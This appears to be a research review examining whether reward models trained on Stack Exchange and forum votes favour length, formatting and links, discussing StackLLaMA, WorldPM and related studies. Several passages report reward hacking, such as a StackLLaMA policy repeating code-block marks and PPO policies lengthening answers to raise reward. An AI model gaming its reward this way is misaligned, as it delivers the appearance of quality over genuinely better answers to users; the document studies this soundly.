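The three samples illustrate how an answer can gain length and structure without answering the question any better. They can't show that PPO made formatting more common, let alone that the reward model caused it, because Singhal and colleagues didn't count lists, headings or code blocks across their 500 test answers.

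### Other policies trained on Stack votes

Hugging Face trained its own policy, StackLLaMA, a few months earlier. Singhal and colleagues adapted the same pipeline, so their measurements are probably the closest available evidence of how such a model behaves. Hugging Face did not report answer lengths. The training code it presents passes a "length sampler" to the function that generates answers. This limits how long each answer can be, so the policy could not show much growth in length.

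Hugging Face reported that in some failed attempts, the model repeated code-block marks and its reward rose. This is the clearest case in the Stack Exchange work of a policy exploiting formatting. The marks were obviously useless, so the developers noticed them and discarded those runs. Growth in length is harder to notice as an exploit, because longer answers with bold headings look like progress. *StackLlama* says that the KL penalty should generally prevent this kind of exploit, but in experiments by Singhal and colleagues, tripling the penalty did very little to limit length.

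**A small model for Python questions.** In *Reinforcement learning for question answering in programming domain using public community scoring*, Gorbatovski and Kovalchuk (2024) trained GPT Neo 125M, which is about fifty times smaller than LLaMA-7B, on Stack Overflow questions about using Python libraries. They removed every question and answer that contained code blocks, links or images, partly because they had no good way to evaluate generated code. This also ruled out most of the formatting shortcuts, including the one StackLLaMA learned to exploit.

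One reward model, trained on the votes by regression, learned to predict a normalised vote score for each answer. A second learned from pairs of answers with the Bradley-Terry loss, using a scoring rule close to that of Askell and colleagues. Training was stable with the regression reward. With the pairwise reward, it never stabilised, and the policy began to produce repeated words and incoherent sentences, even though formatting was not a factor.

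This shouldn't be attributed to the votes. After the filtering, only 1,804 pairs of human answers remained, so Gorbatovski and Kovalchuk had the SFT model write 6,872 more answers and labelled them as worse than the human ones. If they used all of these, about 79% of the pairs compared a human answer with a machine-written one. The pairwise reward model reached 95% accuracy, compared with 70% for the Stack model, but much of that may come from recognising machine text. That ability isn't much help in training a policy, because all of the policy's answers are machine text.

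The scale of the rewards may also have mattered. For answers from the SFT model, the pairwise scores were spread about 12 times as widely as the regression scores (a standard deviation of 1.01 against 0.086). With the same KL penalty, the pairwise reward would pull the policy about 12 times as hard. Gorbatovski and Kovalchuk used a penalty that adjusts during training, which should have partly compensated for the difference in scale, but evidently not enough.

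The reward for Gorbatovski and Kovalchuk's successful policy rose far more than any measure outside the reward models, which is a reason for caution about treating higher reward as evidence of better answers. Its average regression reward rose by almost half, from 0.126 to 0.187. Two standard measures of how much its answers overlap with the human ones hardly changed, one going from 0.0484 to 0.0489 and the other from 0.1903 to 0.1884. Overlap is a crude measure of quality, since two correct answers may share few words. Gorbatovski and Kovalchuk compared their models by reward, overlap and usefulness rather than by length, so their results don't show whether the answers got longer.

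*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) shows the effect on skills more clearly. They trained Tülu 2 13B, a larger, general chat model, on 14 preference datasets, including Stack Exchange votes, and tested the resulting models on 11 benchmarks. "Instruction following" includes benchmarks where an AI judge compares answers, while the coding benchmarks run the model's programs to see if they work. Some of the scores for Stack Exchange are below.

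| Training | Pairs | Coding | Truthfulness | Instruction following | Average of all categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | – | 45.1 | 56.6 | 44.2 | 56.8 |
| DPO | 500,000 | 39.6 | 67.4 | 44.6 | 57.8 |
| DPO | 60,908 | 42.4 | 56.2 | 46.7 | 56.7 |
| PPO | 60,908 | 46.4 | 54.2 | 47.4 | 57.3 |

DPO on half a million Stack Exchange preferences made the model noticeably worse at programming, even though the network is best known for that subject. DPO on Reddit votes from SHP-2 lowered the coding score by about as much, to 40.3. Perhaps the model learned to write like a forum user, who explains an idea and shows a fragment of code, when the benchmark requires a complete program. Or the problem may be DPO, because PPO on a smaller sample of the Stack Exchange votes raised the coding score slightly. DPO trains on text that other people wrote, while PPO trains on the policy's own answers,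 so PPO may disturb existing skills less.

Longer answers could have produced the 3.2-point gain in instruction following under PPO if the AI judges favour them. Ivison and colleagues don't break this gain down by length for the Stack policies. Length is a harder explanation to apply to the coding and truthfulness scores, which moved by as much as 10 points in opposite directions, so training on votes changed more than answer length.

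## Links, evidence and thoroughness in a preference model built on upvotes

In *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering*, a team at Microsoft Research trained a reward model on Stack Exchange votes alone. It gave ChatGPT's answers low scores, although people rated them highly. A model that simply favoured long, tidy text should have given those answers high scores. The team then added training pairs for several written principles, including evidence and thoroughness, and measured how each addition changed the scores. They didn't train a policy, so their results concern only the reward model.

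### A loss with a margin

The main model starts from Flan-T5 base, an open language model with about 220 million parameters, roughly a thirtieth of the size of LLaMA-7B. Its vote pairs come from the 905,000 Stack Exchange posts described earlier. Instead of the Bradley-Terry loss, the researchers used

$$L = \max\big(0,\ \lambda - (r_{\text{better}} - r_{\text{worse}})\big)$$

where the margin $\lambda$ is the base-10 logarithm of the vote ratio. The loss reaches zero once the gap between the scores equals the margin, and the model gains nothing from a wider gap. ChatGPT's answers have no votes, so pairs that include them use a fixed margin of 0.25, which matches a vote lead of about 78%.

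This loss can exaggerate a shortcut. Suppose again that the longer answer wins 60% of pairs and that length is the only feature the model can use, and give every pair the same margin. If the model scores the longer answer $d$ points higher, with $d$ no larger than $\lambda$, its average loss is

$$0.6(\lambda - d) + 0.4(\lambda + d) = \lambda - 0.2d$$

This loss keeps falling until $d$ equals the full margin. The best gap would be the same if the longer answer won 90% of pairs, whereas under the Bradley-Terry loss it depends on how often the longer answer wins. So one might expect this reward model to rely on length even more than the Stack model of Singhal and colleagues.

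### Low scores for answers that people liked

Paid annotators compared 556 of ChatGPT's answers with the top-voted human answer to the same question and preferred ChatGPT's 57% of the time. The vote-only model tended to score ChatGPT's answers below the top-voted ones. When ChatGPT based its answers on relevant search results, the model tended to score them below even human answers to a different question.

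The strongest evidence that the vote-only model did not rely mainly on length comes from merged answers. The Microsoft researchers had ChatGPT combine the two top-voted answers to a question into one, which would usually be longer than either. Annotators preferred the merged answer to the top-voted one 80.3% of the time, but the vote-only model preferred it in only 25.7% of pairs.

The model also did badly when language models had written both answers. On a set of 500 hard questions, such as how international agreements have influenced economic globalization, annotators preferred GPT-4's answer to ChatGPT's 94% of the time, but the vote-only model agreed with them 28% of the time. Across nine kinds of pairs, it agreed with the annotators 38.3% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Among seven sources of answers, it gave the best average rank to text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model,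 while GPT-4, acting as judge, ranked that model last. The paper doesn't give the answers' lengths, but the older model probably didn't write the longest ones.

The researchers blame differences in style, noise in the votes and the shortage of off-topic answers on Stack Exchange. Style is a plausible cause, because a model trained only on human posts can't be expected to score ChatGPT's style sensibly. The shortage of off-topic answers matters too. When the researchers added pairs that penalise such answers, the share of merged answers that beat the top-voted one rose from 25.7% to 47.0%. Unfamiliar style is probably not the whole explanation, because the researchers describe the added pairs as human-written, although their check with annotators lists one kind of ChatGPT pair under the same heading.

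Length could have contributed to the low scores. The paper includes a ChatGPT answer of about 90 words to a question from Stack Exchange's Workplace site, where human answers average 203 words. If ChatGPT's answers were generally short, a preference for length would have lowered their scores, but it wouldn't explain the merged answers.

This is compatible with Singhal and colleagues' finding that reward rises with length among answers from one language model. Suppose a reward model adds 0.5 points each time an answer doubles in length and subtracts 1 point for machine style. A 200-word ChatGPT answer then scores 0.5 points below a 100-word human answer, but 0.5 points above a 100-word ChatGPT answer. PPO compares the policy's answers only with one another, so if they all lose the same point for style, the policy can still raise its reward by writing more.

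### Turning principles into pairs

For each principle, the Microsoft researchers built pairs of answers in which one should be better in a particular way, then checked whether annotators agreed.

| Principle | Better answer | Worse answer | How often people preferred the "better" one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | More votes | Fewer votes | 79.1% (top-voted against worst) |
| Relevance | Answers the question | Popular answer to a similar question | 73.9% (with a top-voted answer) |
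| Groundedness | ChatGPT with search results | ChatGPT from memory | 57.4% |
| Truthfulness | ChatGPT's answer | A version with false claims | 71.9% from memory, 74.5% with search results |
| Relevant evidence | ChatGPT with relevant passages | ChatGPT with irrelevant passages | 89.0% |
| Thoroughness | ChatGPT's merger of the top two human answers | Human answer with fewer votes than either | 80.3% against the top answer, 82.7% against the second |

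For the relevance pairs, the researchers were more likely to pick off-topic answers with more votes. A popular off-topic answer should be about as long and as polished as a good on-topic one, so the model has to distinguish them by whether they fit the question. Singhal and colleagues' random pairs work similarly. For truthfulness, ChatGPT listed the claims in an answer, corrupted some of them and rewrote the answer around the false ones. In one case it changed only one word, turning "it takes one to know one" into "it takes one to know none".

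The prompt for the grounded answers gave ChatGPT passages from a Bing search and asked it to cite them in the form "(Passage 4)". It also asked for a useful, thorough, well-structured and concise answer. Annotators only slightly preferred these answers to ones generated without the passages. The researchers suspect that ChatGPT's training had already given it enough information to answer most of the questions.

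They also had a rule to drop any type of pair if people preferred the "better" answer less than 70% of the time. The pair that defines groundedness fails this test, at 57.4%. Two other pairs under the same heading pass. In these, ChatGPT's evidence-based answer beat an off-topic human answer 83.9% of the time and the worst human answer 88.8% of the time. If only those two remained, the "evidence" training mostly taught the model that a machine-written answer can beat a bad human one.

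The relevant-evidence pairs are a better test of evidence because ChatGPT wrote both answers and had passages for both, but the prompts still differed. For the worse answer, the researchers told ChatGPT to use only the irrelevant passages and none of its own knowledge, and they didn't ask for good structure.

The annotators' guidelines define a thorough answer as one that covers the full scope of the question, including different perspectives and likely outcomes. They treat long, rambling or repetitive answers as a failure of relevance, so the researchers clearly didn't equate thoroughness with length. To get preference pairs, the researchers assumed that two good answers by different people would cover more together than either does alone, and they merged answers for 69,000 questions.

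ChatGPT could paste the two answers together instead of merging them. To catch this, the researchers measured the share of each original's short word sequences that reappeared in the merged answer, and added the two shares. A total of 2 means everything from both originals survived. They kept answers with totals between 0.35 and 1.85. This removes pasted answers but doesn't control length. A merged answer of about 160 words that kept 80% of two unrelated 100-word originals would score about 1.6 and pass.

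### Which pairs changed the scores

The researchers added the principles one at a time and trained every model for 16,000 steps, so that later versions didn't benefit from more training. Each row in the table below includes the pairs from the rows before it. One column gives the results when the model also read the search passages alongside an answer.

| Training pairs | Grounded answer beats answer from memory | Same, with passages shown | Relevant evidence beats irrelevant | Merged answer beats top-voted | Agreement with people on hard questions |
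|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes only | 70.0% | 64.0% | 30.9% | 25.7% | 38.3% |
| + relevance | 77.7% | 53.9% | 52.8% | 47.0% | 34.2% |
| + groundedness | 76.4% | 69.5% | 82.3% | 66.3% | 56.5% |
| + truthfulness | 71.3% | 22.8% | 76.0% | 58.2% | Not given |
| + relevant evidence | 55.1% | 73.7% | 91.4% | 59.7% | 65.9% |
| + thoroughness | 53.4% | 79.0% | 92.8% | 97.4% | 66.8% |

The vote-only model already preferred ChatGPT's grounded answer to its answer from memory in 70% of pairs, so its low scores for grounded answers don't reflect an aversion to evidence. It could, however, have been choosing the longer answer. For the Workplace question, the grounded answer has about 165 words and the answer from memory about 90. When both answers used passages, the vote-only model usually chose the one with irrelevant evidence.

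The groundedness pairs raised agreement with people the most, by 22 points. They also made the model score grounded answers above answers from memory more often (69.5% of the time, up from 53.9%), but only when it had access to the passages. The gain in agreement may therefore come partly from better use of evidence and partly from corrected scores for machine-written text in general.

The 22.8% is odd because it means that, after truthfulness training, a model given the passages usually preferred the answer that hadn't used them. This may be because the false answers were corrupted versions of grounded ones, so the model learned to give lower scores to text that resembled the passages. The relevant-evidence pairs corrected this. The final model chose the grounded answer 79.0% of the time when given the passages and 53.4% without them, so it apparently rewarded the use of evidence only when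 that evidence was in its input.

### Against StackLLaMA and OpenAssistant

*Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering* also includes two public reward models with about 7 billion parameters, Hugging Face's StackLLaMA reward model and one from OpenAssistant, an open chatbot project. The researchers tested both on human judgements of WebGPT's answers and on ranking forum answers, but not on the 500 hard questions. In the ranking tests, each question came with about four of its own answers and more than 40 off-topic ones. The score is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the top-voted answer, so 1 is perfect, and always placing that answer second would give 0.5.

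| Ranking by | Stack Exchange | Explain Like I'm Five | WebGPT accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length alone | 0.15 | 0.06 | 56.7% |
| OpenAssistant | 0.25 | 0.13 | 76.5% |
| StackLLaMA | 0.27 | 0.08 | 56.1% |
| Votes only | 0.31 | 0.11 | 51.1% |
| Votes and relevance | 0.64 | 0.55 | 55.7% |
| All principles | 0.65 | 0.54 | 58.1% |

The large lead in ranking comes almost entirely from the relevance pairs, which train the model to reject off-topic answers like those that make up most of these tests. StackLLaMA had no such training, so the comparison is weak evidence about which model better judges on-topic answers.

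WebGPT is the fairer test for StackLLaMA. On that dataset, the full Microsoft model scored only 2 points higher than StackLLaMA, which did slightly worse than a rule that always chooses the longer answer. OpenAssistant's 76.5% isn't comparable because its developers trained it on WebGPT data. The vote-only model was right 51.1% of the time, well below the length rule, so its choices can't have closely followed length on these answers.

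### Thoroughness is not length

An answer is thorough if it covers what the question needs, which a short answer can do when the question is narrow. A long answer may repeat itself or wander. The Microsoft researchers give an example in which the longer of two answers is less thorough. The question is why conferences that hide authors' names from reviewers still collect those names. ChatGPT's merged answer has about 110 words and gives three reasons: finding conflicts of interest, keeping authors from reviewing their own papers, and preventing authors from being added or removed after acceptance. ChatGPT's answer from memory has about 130 words but makes fewer specific points.

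A test with many pairs like this would separate thoroughness from length and machine style. But the thoroughness pairs compare a merged answer with a human one, so the winner is machine-written, usually longer and probably more complete. The final model could reach 97.4% by recognising any of these traits. People preferred the merged answer 80.3% of the time. A model with only a mild preference for merged answers can still pick them nearly every time, but 97.4% is also what one would expect if the model recognised them by their machine style.

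Thoroughness training raised the score on merged answers by nearly 38 points but agreement with people on the hard questions by less than 1 point. When the researchers trained a larger model with margins based on GPT-4's scores instead of a fixed margin, its preference for merged answers over top-voted ones fell from 99.0% to 59.0%. They concluded that models trained with fixed margins can overfit to the style and length of machine-written answers.

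The researchers report one direct comparison of scores with length, for answers by Vicuna, an open chatbot. Longer answers tended to get lower scores when Vicuna answered from memory (a correlation of −0.7), but slightly higher scores when it searched the web and used the preference model to choose passages (0.13). The researchers suggest that extra words without evidence are unlikely to help. This is reasonable, but the paper doesn't make clear what assigned the scores, and the correlations can't separate the effect of length from the effect of what the extra words contained.

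Annotators marked flaws in the answers to the hard questions, and called 37.2% of ChatGPT's answers too narrow, compared with 4.0% of GPT-4's. Using these labels to compare narrow and complete answers of equal length would have been a better test of whether the preference model rewards coverage, but the paper doesn't report this comparison.

*DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) held length roughly constant by grouping AI-written research reports on the same question whose lengths, excluding web addresses, differed by no more than 10%. AI judges ranked the reports with detailed rubrics, and people who had or were studying for doctorates checked the rankings. Some rubrics measured only how many key insights a report covered, while others also rewarded depth, readability and following instructions.

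Eight of the nine conventional reward models tested picked the better of two reports 59% to 68% of the time, while the best general language models did so over 80% of the time. Reward models can therefore recognise something like thoroughness without using length as a cue, though not very reliably. None of these reward models was trained on votes alone, so the result doesn't establish what a model learns from votes.

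### Do vote-trained models reward links?

Links had at most a weak association with human readers' votes. Whether a reward model can learn even that association depends on how its developers prepared the data. Stanford removed most link addresses from SHP, and Gorbatovski and Kovalchuk discarded every post with a link. For *StackExchange Paired*, Hugging Face converted web pages to Markdown, a plain-text format that can include link addresses, and none of the processing steps it lists removes them. A model trained on those pairs could therefore learn to recognise links.

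A reward model that sees only the answer can't follow a link, as a reader can, to check whether the source supports the claim. It can at most learn which kinds of links tend to appear in popular posts. The Microsoft researchers listed web addresses among the misleading signals that their relevance pairs should counteract, but didn't measure whether scores depended on them. Their evidence pairs can't be used to test this either, because the answers in them cite numbered passages instead of web addresses.

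Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) ran the closest test of links in *From Lists to Emojis*. They removed only the links from 200 machine-written answers and had seven judges compare the two versions. A judge unaffected by links should choose each version about half the time. GPT-4 Turbo chose the linked version 87% of the time, and the reward model ArmoRM chose it 27% of the time. FsfairX, a reward model trained on a mixture of datasets that includes SHP, chose it 64.5% of the time.

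FsfairX was trained only partly on votes, and they are an unlikely source of its preference for links, since SHP contains few link addresses. Links are also rare in FsfairX's full training mixture, appearing in 2.15% of the preferred answers and 1.89% of the others. The model could still have learned the preference from these few examples. Zhang and colleagues raised another reward model's preference for lists from 51% to 77.5% by adding pairs of answers that differed only in whether they used a list, and these pairs made up only 0.7% of the training data. A few links in forum pairs should have a weaker effect, because those answers differ in many ways at once.

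Liu and colleagues also removed the web addresses from every research report in each comparison, and the accuracy of the reward models barely changed. The models may still have rewarded links, because a model that scores reports higher for their links could rank them in the same order once the links were removed from all of them.

None of these studies changes only the links in an answer and measures the score from a model trained on votes alone, so the claim that such models favour answers with many links is untested. The StackLLaMA reward model is public and would be a good place to start. One could score Stack Exchange answers in their original form, with the link addresses deleted but the visible text kept, and with the addresses replaced by those of irrelevant pages. If deleting the addresses lowered the score but replacing them did not, the model would be rewarding the presence of a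 link, whether or not the link supported anything.

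## Fifteen million Stack Exchange pairs: reliance on length and formatting as training grows

Singhal and colleagues measured a reward model's reliance on length once, after training on 100,000 pairs of Stack Exchange answers. In *WorldPM* (May 2025), researchers from Alibaba's Qwen team and Fudan University measured it repeatedly while training models of three sizes on about 15 million pairs. They found that the models relied on length and formatting more than the voters did, but this reliance tended to fall with more data and larger models.

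### Choosing a forum

The team first compared three forums: Stack Exchange, Reddit and Quora. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model from Alibaba, on 800,000 preference pairs from each and tested the results on five sets of machine-written answers. Stack Exchange came first on all five. These are the accuracies for the Reddit and Stack Exchange models:

| Benchmark | What makes an answer "better" | Reddit | Stack Exchange |
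|---|---|---|---|
| PPE, human part | Users of Chatbot Arena preferred it | 55.1% | 62.8% |
| PPE, objective part | It is correct | 59.4% | 62.1% |
| RMB | GPT-4 preferred it, with human checks | 59.5% | 76.7% |
| RewardBench | Depends on the category (chat, reasoning, safety) | 77.0% | 84.4% |
| RM-Bench | Mostly that it contains no error | 60.7% | 72.5% |

A model trained only on the mathematics site did about as well as one trained on all of Stack Exchange, even on general chat. The team concluded that preferences carry over from one subject to another. But surface features would also carry over, since a long answer is equally easy to recognise in any subject.

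The table also doesn't show which forum's votes make a model rely more on length. The team analyzed style only on Stack Exchange, so the decline it found there may not occur with Reddit votes.

Another way to filter the data was to drop every pair in which an existing reward model, Qwen-2.5-72B-RM, disagreed with the voters. This raised the Quora model's RewardBench accuracy from 69.0% to 85.4% but barely helped on Stack Exchange, where accuracy went from 84.4% to 84.9%. Models trained only on the Stack Exchange pairs where the existing reward model disagreed with the voters chose the worse answer on RewardBench about 80% of the time or more. Reversing their choices would have made them roughly as accurate as models trained on the pairs that passed the filter.

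The team decided against filtering, even though the voters may have been wrong in those pairs. They argue that training on the pairs the filter kept may teach the new model the filtering model's own preferences. If the filtering model favoured long answers, the new model would learn to favour them too. Leaving the data unfiltered also makes the style analysis easier to interpret, because any preference for length in the training labels came from the votes.

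#### Does a one-vote lead count?

The team also trained separate models on pairs with narrow and wide vote leads and described the results as similar. There are some differences in the details:

| Lead in votes | PPE, human part | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 63.1% | 79.9% | 75.2% |
| 3–5 | 62.6% | 84.2% | 73.6% |
| 6–10 | 62.3% | 85.5% | 73.2% |
| 11 or more | 62.5% | 85.2% | 71.1% |

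The model trained on pairs with the narrowest vote margins scored about 5 points lower than the others on RewardBench. It scored highest on RM-Bench, which depends heavily on spotting mistakes, and accuracy there fell steadily as the margin grew. Perhaps wide margins on a forum reflect presentation and popularity more than narrow ones do, though differences of this size could also be due to chance in training. On Reddit, Cho and colleagues found that clear winners were about 15% longer than narrow winners. *WorldPM* gives no such figure for Stack Exchange, so training on wide margins may make a model rely more on length even when benchmark scores hardly change.

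The team suggests that longer replies get slightly more upvotes across Stack Exchange because they usually take more effort and so may be better. But this correlation mixes popular questions with obscure ones, so it is only weak evidence of which of two answers to the same question will get more upvotes, and one needs to look at the pairs to find that out.

### A single pass through the data

For the main experiment, the team trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 72 billion parameters, using the Bradley-Terry loss. Training ran for 1,536 steps of 10,000 pairs each. The models went through the data only once, so they couldn't lower their loss by memorising pairs.

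The 72B model's training loss fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of pairs, so each doubling of the data brought a similar improvement. After about 12.6 million pairs, the loss dropped suddenly. The team calls this a "moment of epiphany" and suggests that the model had found a more general way to represent preferences. That is possible, but one drop in one run is weak evidence for it, and an unusual stretch of training data might also cause such a drop.

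In one training pair printed in the paper, someone on the physics site asks whether a planet orbiting alone around a star could have gravity. The preferred answer, with 4 votes, explains in about 100 words that everything with mass has gravity. The other answer has no votes and is more than three times as long. Most of it is about how planets come to keep one face towards their star, and it recommends a book by Isaac Asimov. A model that favours length will get this pair wrong unless it can detect that most of the longer answer is irrelevant.

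### Comparing the models with the voters

To measure reliance on style, the team used Stack Exchange pairs held back from training. For each pair, they recorded which answer was longer, which had more Markdown markup, which the voters preferred and which the reward model scored higher. (Elsewhere in the paper, the team counts lists, headers and bold text as markup.) They then computed phi coefficients for length and for markup, first with the voters' choices and then with the model's.

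The voters' phi was positive for both length and markup, and the models' phi was higher than the voters' for both. Length had a stronger correlation than markup for voters and models alike. The models' phi tended to decline as they saw more data, and larger models tended to have a lower phi than smaller ones. *WorldPM* plots these values without listing them, but its learning curves allow an estimate of the gap between models and voters.

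### Which pairs the models learned late

The team split the held-out pairs by whether the longer or the shorter answer had won. Very early in training, the model was right on 82% of the pairs where the longer answer had won, but only 57% of those where the shorter one had. The first figure stayed roughly level for the rest of training, while the second rose with the logarithm of the amount of data.

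To turn these figures into a phi, we need to know how often the longer answer won. The text of the paper doesn't give this share. Suppose it was 60%, close to the 59.6% that Singhal and colleagues found in their Stack pairs. The early model picks the longer answer whenever it is right about the first group or wrong about the second, so the share of pairs in which it does so is

$$0.6 \times 0.82 + 0.4 \times 0.43 = 66.4\%$$

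That gives a phi of about 0.33, compared with 0.2 for the voters. With these two accuracies, the model picks the longer answer more often than the voters did as long as the longer answer won no more than about 70% of the pairs.

The table repeats this arithmetic with the first accuracy held at 82% while the second rises. Only the first row uses accuracies from *WorldPM*; the others are invented.

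| Accuracy where the shorter answer won | Overall accuracy | How often the model picks the longer answer | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57% | 72.0% | 66.4% | 0.33 |
| 65% | 75.2% | 63.2% | 0.26 |
| 73% | 78.4% | 60.0% | 0.20 |
| 82% | 82.0% | 56.4% | 0.13 |

If the longer answer won 60% of pairs and a model was right on 82% of those, it would pick the longer answer as often as the voters did when its accuracy on the other pairs was 73%. The models' phi stayed above the voters' throughout training, so under these assumptions their accuracy on pairs won by the shorter answer never reached 73%. Even after 15 million pairs, a model would still have been wrong on more than 27% of those pairs, compared with 18% of the pairs won by the longer answer.

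### Is this overuse of length?

The team interprets the higher phi as over-reliance. In their account, a model that is undertrained or too small relies mostly on features that are easy to see, and pairs in which the shorter answer won then force it to learn better features.

But a higher phi alone doesn't show this, because turning a slight preference into a yes-or-no choice raises phi even in a model that gives length exactly the weight the votes support.

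A rough calculation suggests that this effect could account for the whole gap. The calculation assumes a reward model whose predicted probabilities are accurate, so that when it gives answers a 70% chance of winning, they win 70% of the time. It also assumes that the difference in score between the longer and the shorter answer is normally distributed. If the longer answer wins 60% of pairs and the model is right 72% of the time overall, it will be right on about 82% of the pairs won by the longer answer and 57% of those won by the shorter, which match the early figures in *WorldPM*.

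The imaginary model also reproduces the later pattern, even though it never gave length too much weight. If it learns more about content and its overall accuracy rises to 78%, its accuracy becomes about 84% on pairs won by the longer answer and 68% on pairs won by the shorter one. Most of the improvement comes from the pairs won by the shorter answer.

The result depends on the longer answer winning 60% of the pairs. If it won only 55%, a model with accurate probabilities and the same overall performance would score about 76% and 64%, so the real model's 82% and 57% would indicate that it overused length. The paper doesn't compare the model's predicted probabilities with how often longer answers won, so it remains unclear whether the model overused length.

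There is stronger evidence outside forum votes that reward models can depart from human preferences. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examined several superficial features and found that their average correlation was +0.36 with trained models' choices but −0.12 with people's, so the models favoured features that people slightly disliked. On Stack Exchange, voters and models favour the same features, and the only dispute is about how strongly.

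### What a falling phi means for a policy

Qwen's *WorldPM-72B* model card says the model becomes more "style-neutral" as it scales up, which is a stronger claim than the phi analysis shows. A model that predicted every vote correctly would have the same positive phi as the voters, so it wouldn't be neutral about style.

A falling phi doesn't even require the model to give less credit for length. Suppose that a reward model always adds 0.41 points to the longer answer, and that everything else in the text contributes a normally distributed difference between the two scores, centred on zero:

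| Standard deviation of everything else | How often the model picks the longer answer | Phi |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 79% | 0.59 |
| 1 | 66% | 0.32 |
| 2 | 58% | 0.16 |

The length bonus is the same in each row. Phi falls only because the model has learned to respond more strongly to other features.

This matters when a developer trains a policy, because the policy can earn the length bonus just by writing more. If the bonus hasn't shrunk, the policy still has an incentive to write long answers, though it now also has more to gain from other improvements. A separate test in *WorldPM* gives better evidence that the bonus itself shrank. The models chose the best of 256 generated answers, and the answers they chose tended to get shorter as training went on.

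The card also gives the model's scores for two answers to a request for tips on sleeping better. One answer offers three numbered tips in about 37 words and scores 0.63. The other, in 21 words of careless slang, suggests going to bed earlier, taking "some pills" or watching television, and scores −1.64. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the first has about a 91% chance of being preferred. It is the better answer, but it is also longer and the only one with a list, so we can't tell from this example which of quality, length and formatting the model rewarded.

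### Lists, headers and bold text

The regression studies of forum votes did not settle whether voters like formatted answers, but *WorldPM* offers initial evidence that they may. On Stack Exchange, the answer with more markup wins more often than not, so a reward model could learn to prefer formatting from the votes.

But longer answers have more room for markup. Suppose that the longer answer has more markup in 70% of pairs and that voters respond only to length, preferring the longer answer 60% of the time. The answer with more markup then wins

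$$0.7 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.4 = 54\%$$

of the pairs. That gives a phi of 0.08, although no voter cares about formatting. The same could be true of the reward model. Comparing answers of similar length would show whether markup has an effect of its own, but the phi analysis treats the two features separately. It also pools all the markup, so it can't show whether voters like lists but dislike bold text, for example. Links aren't among the kinds of markup that the team counts, and neither are code blocks, which the StackLLaMA policy learned to exploit.

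Reliance on other surface features could have stayed the same or grown while reliance on length fell. Lamparth and colleagues collect published evidence that reward models typically depend on several such features at once, including agreement with the user's beliefs. The *WorldPM* team acknowledges that it controlled only for length and Markdown and that emotional and cultural preferences are harder to capture.

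### Why the 2023 result looks different

Singhal and colleagues concluded that their reward models had trouble learning from most pairs and fell back on length. The *WorldPM* team found models that kept learning from the pairs in which length was misleading. The two experiments differed in several ways:

| | Singhal and colleagues | WorldPM |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | LLaMA-7B | Qwen2.5, from 1.5B to 72B |
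| Stack Exchange pairs | 100,000 | About 15 million |
| Passes through the data | Five | One |
| Answers used to measure length | Eight generated by one language model | Two written by people |
| Measure | Correlation between length and reward | Phi between being longer and scoring higher |

The amount of data is the most likely reason for the different conclusions about learning. At 10,000 pairs per step, the first 100,000 pairs take up only 10 of the 1,536 steps in *WorldPM*. The Stack model of 2023 may therefore resemble a WorldPM model near the start of training, when it was much more accurate on pairs won by the longer answer than on pairs won by the shorter one. Their overall accuracies are also close. The Stack model reached 70%, and the early WorldPM model would be at about 72% if the longer answer won 60% of pairs. Singhal and colleagues trained on their pairs five times, but repeating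 the same pairs helps much less than adding new ones in which the longer answer loses.

Model size probably also contributed. Singhal and colleagues saw only a slight gain in accuracy from moving to a 13-billion-parameter model, but they were still training on small datasets, which may have left a larger model little more to learn. Qwen2.5 is also a later and generally more capable family than the original LLaMA, so it may have been better at judging content from the start.

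The Stack model's length correlation of 0.55 can't be compared with a phi, because a model with a modest phi on human pairs could still have a high length correlation on a single language model's answers, which are more uniform. The two experiments agree on human pairs. Most of the Stack model's confident mistakes were on pairs where the shorter answer had won, and the early WorldPM model was also weakest on such pairs.

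More votes and larger models probably reduce the share of a reward model's choices that length decides, at least among human answers on Stack Exchange. It is less certain how much they reduce the length correlation among a policy's own answers, which is the one that matters during PPO. One could test this by scoring the same sets of eight generated answers with versions of the same model saved after 100,000 and 15 million pairs, then comparing the two versions' length correlations.

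### Work since 2025

Nobody appears to have repeated the style analysis. Outsiders can test the finished 72B model, but they would need smaller models or versions saved during training to follow the decline. The model card lists only the 72B model and three versions of it that Qwen fine-tuned on other preference data.

Several later projects have scaled up reward models in other ways. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) used 26 million preference pairs, more than *WorldPM*, but people and AI systems had curated them, so its results don't show what a model learns from raw votes. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) presents scaling laws for a different kind of reward-model pre-training. *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision* uses no human labels and takes its preference pairs from the beginnings and continuations of web documents. Training on 11 million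 tokens of mathematical web text steadily improved scores on RewardBench.

*KARMA* (2026) is closer to the forum work. It describes a reward model with about a billion parameters, trained on roughly 360,000 examples to predict whether Reddit users would reward a response, and then used for PPO. This is a small fraction of the data in *WorldPM*. Judging by *WorldPM*'s learning curves, a small model trained on so few examples should be more prone to rely on length.

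Unusually, though, the *KARMA* model's input includes other replies to the same comment, along with the original post and the parent comment. The model could therefore learn directly to favour answers that are long relative to the other replies, as voters seem to do. This could strengthen or weaken the incentive to write more during PPO, depending on which replies the developers place next to the policy's answer. If those replies are short, even a moderately long answer would be long by comparison.

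## Judging vote-trained reward models with length and formatting held constant

A reward model that favours long answers will look accurate on a test where people preferred the longer answer, and inaccurate on one where the longer answer is usually wrong. One way to avoid this is to compare only answers of similar length, as Singhal and colleagues did by sorting answers into length bins. But some bins hold too few answers to give reliable averages. Another is to keep all the answers and use a regression to estimate how much of the result came from length.

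### Taking length out of a judge's verdicts

AlpacaEval is a benchmark of 805 instructions. The tested model and a fixed baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, respond to each instruction. A judge, also based on GPT-4 Turbo, estimates the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities.

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed how easily length can change this score. GPT-4 Turbo won 22.9% of comparisons with its own ordinary answers when told to be concise, and 64.3% when asked for as much detail as possible.

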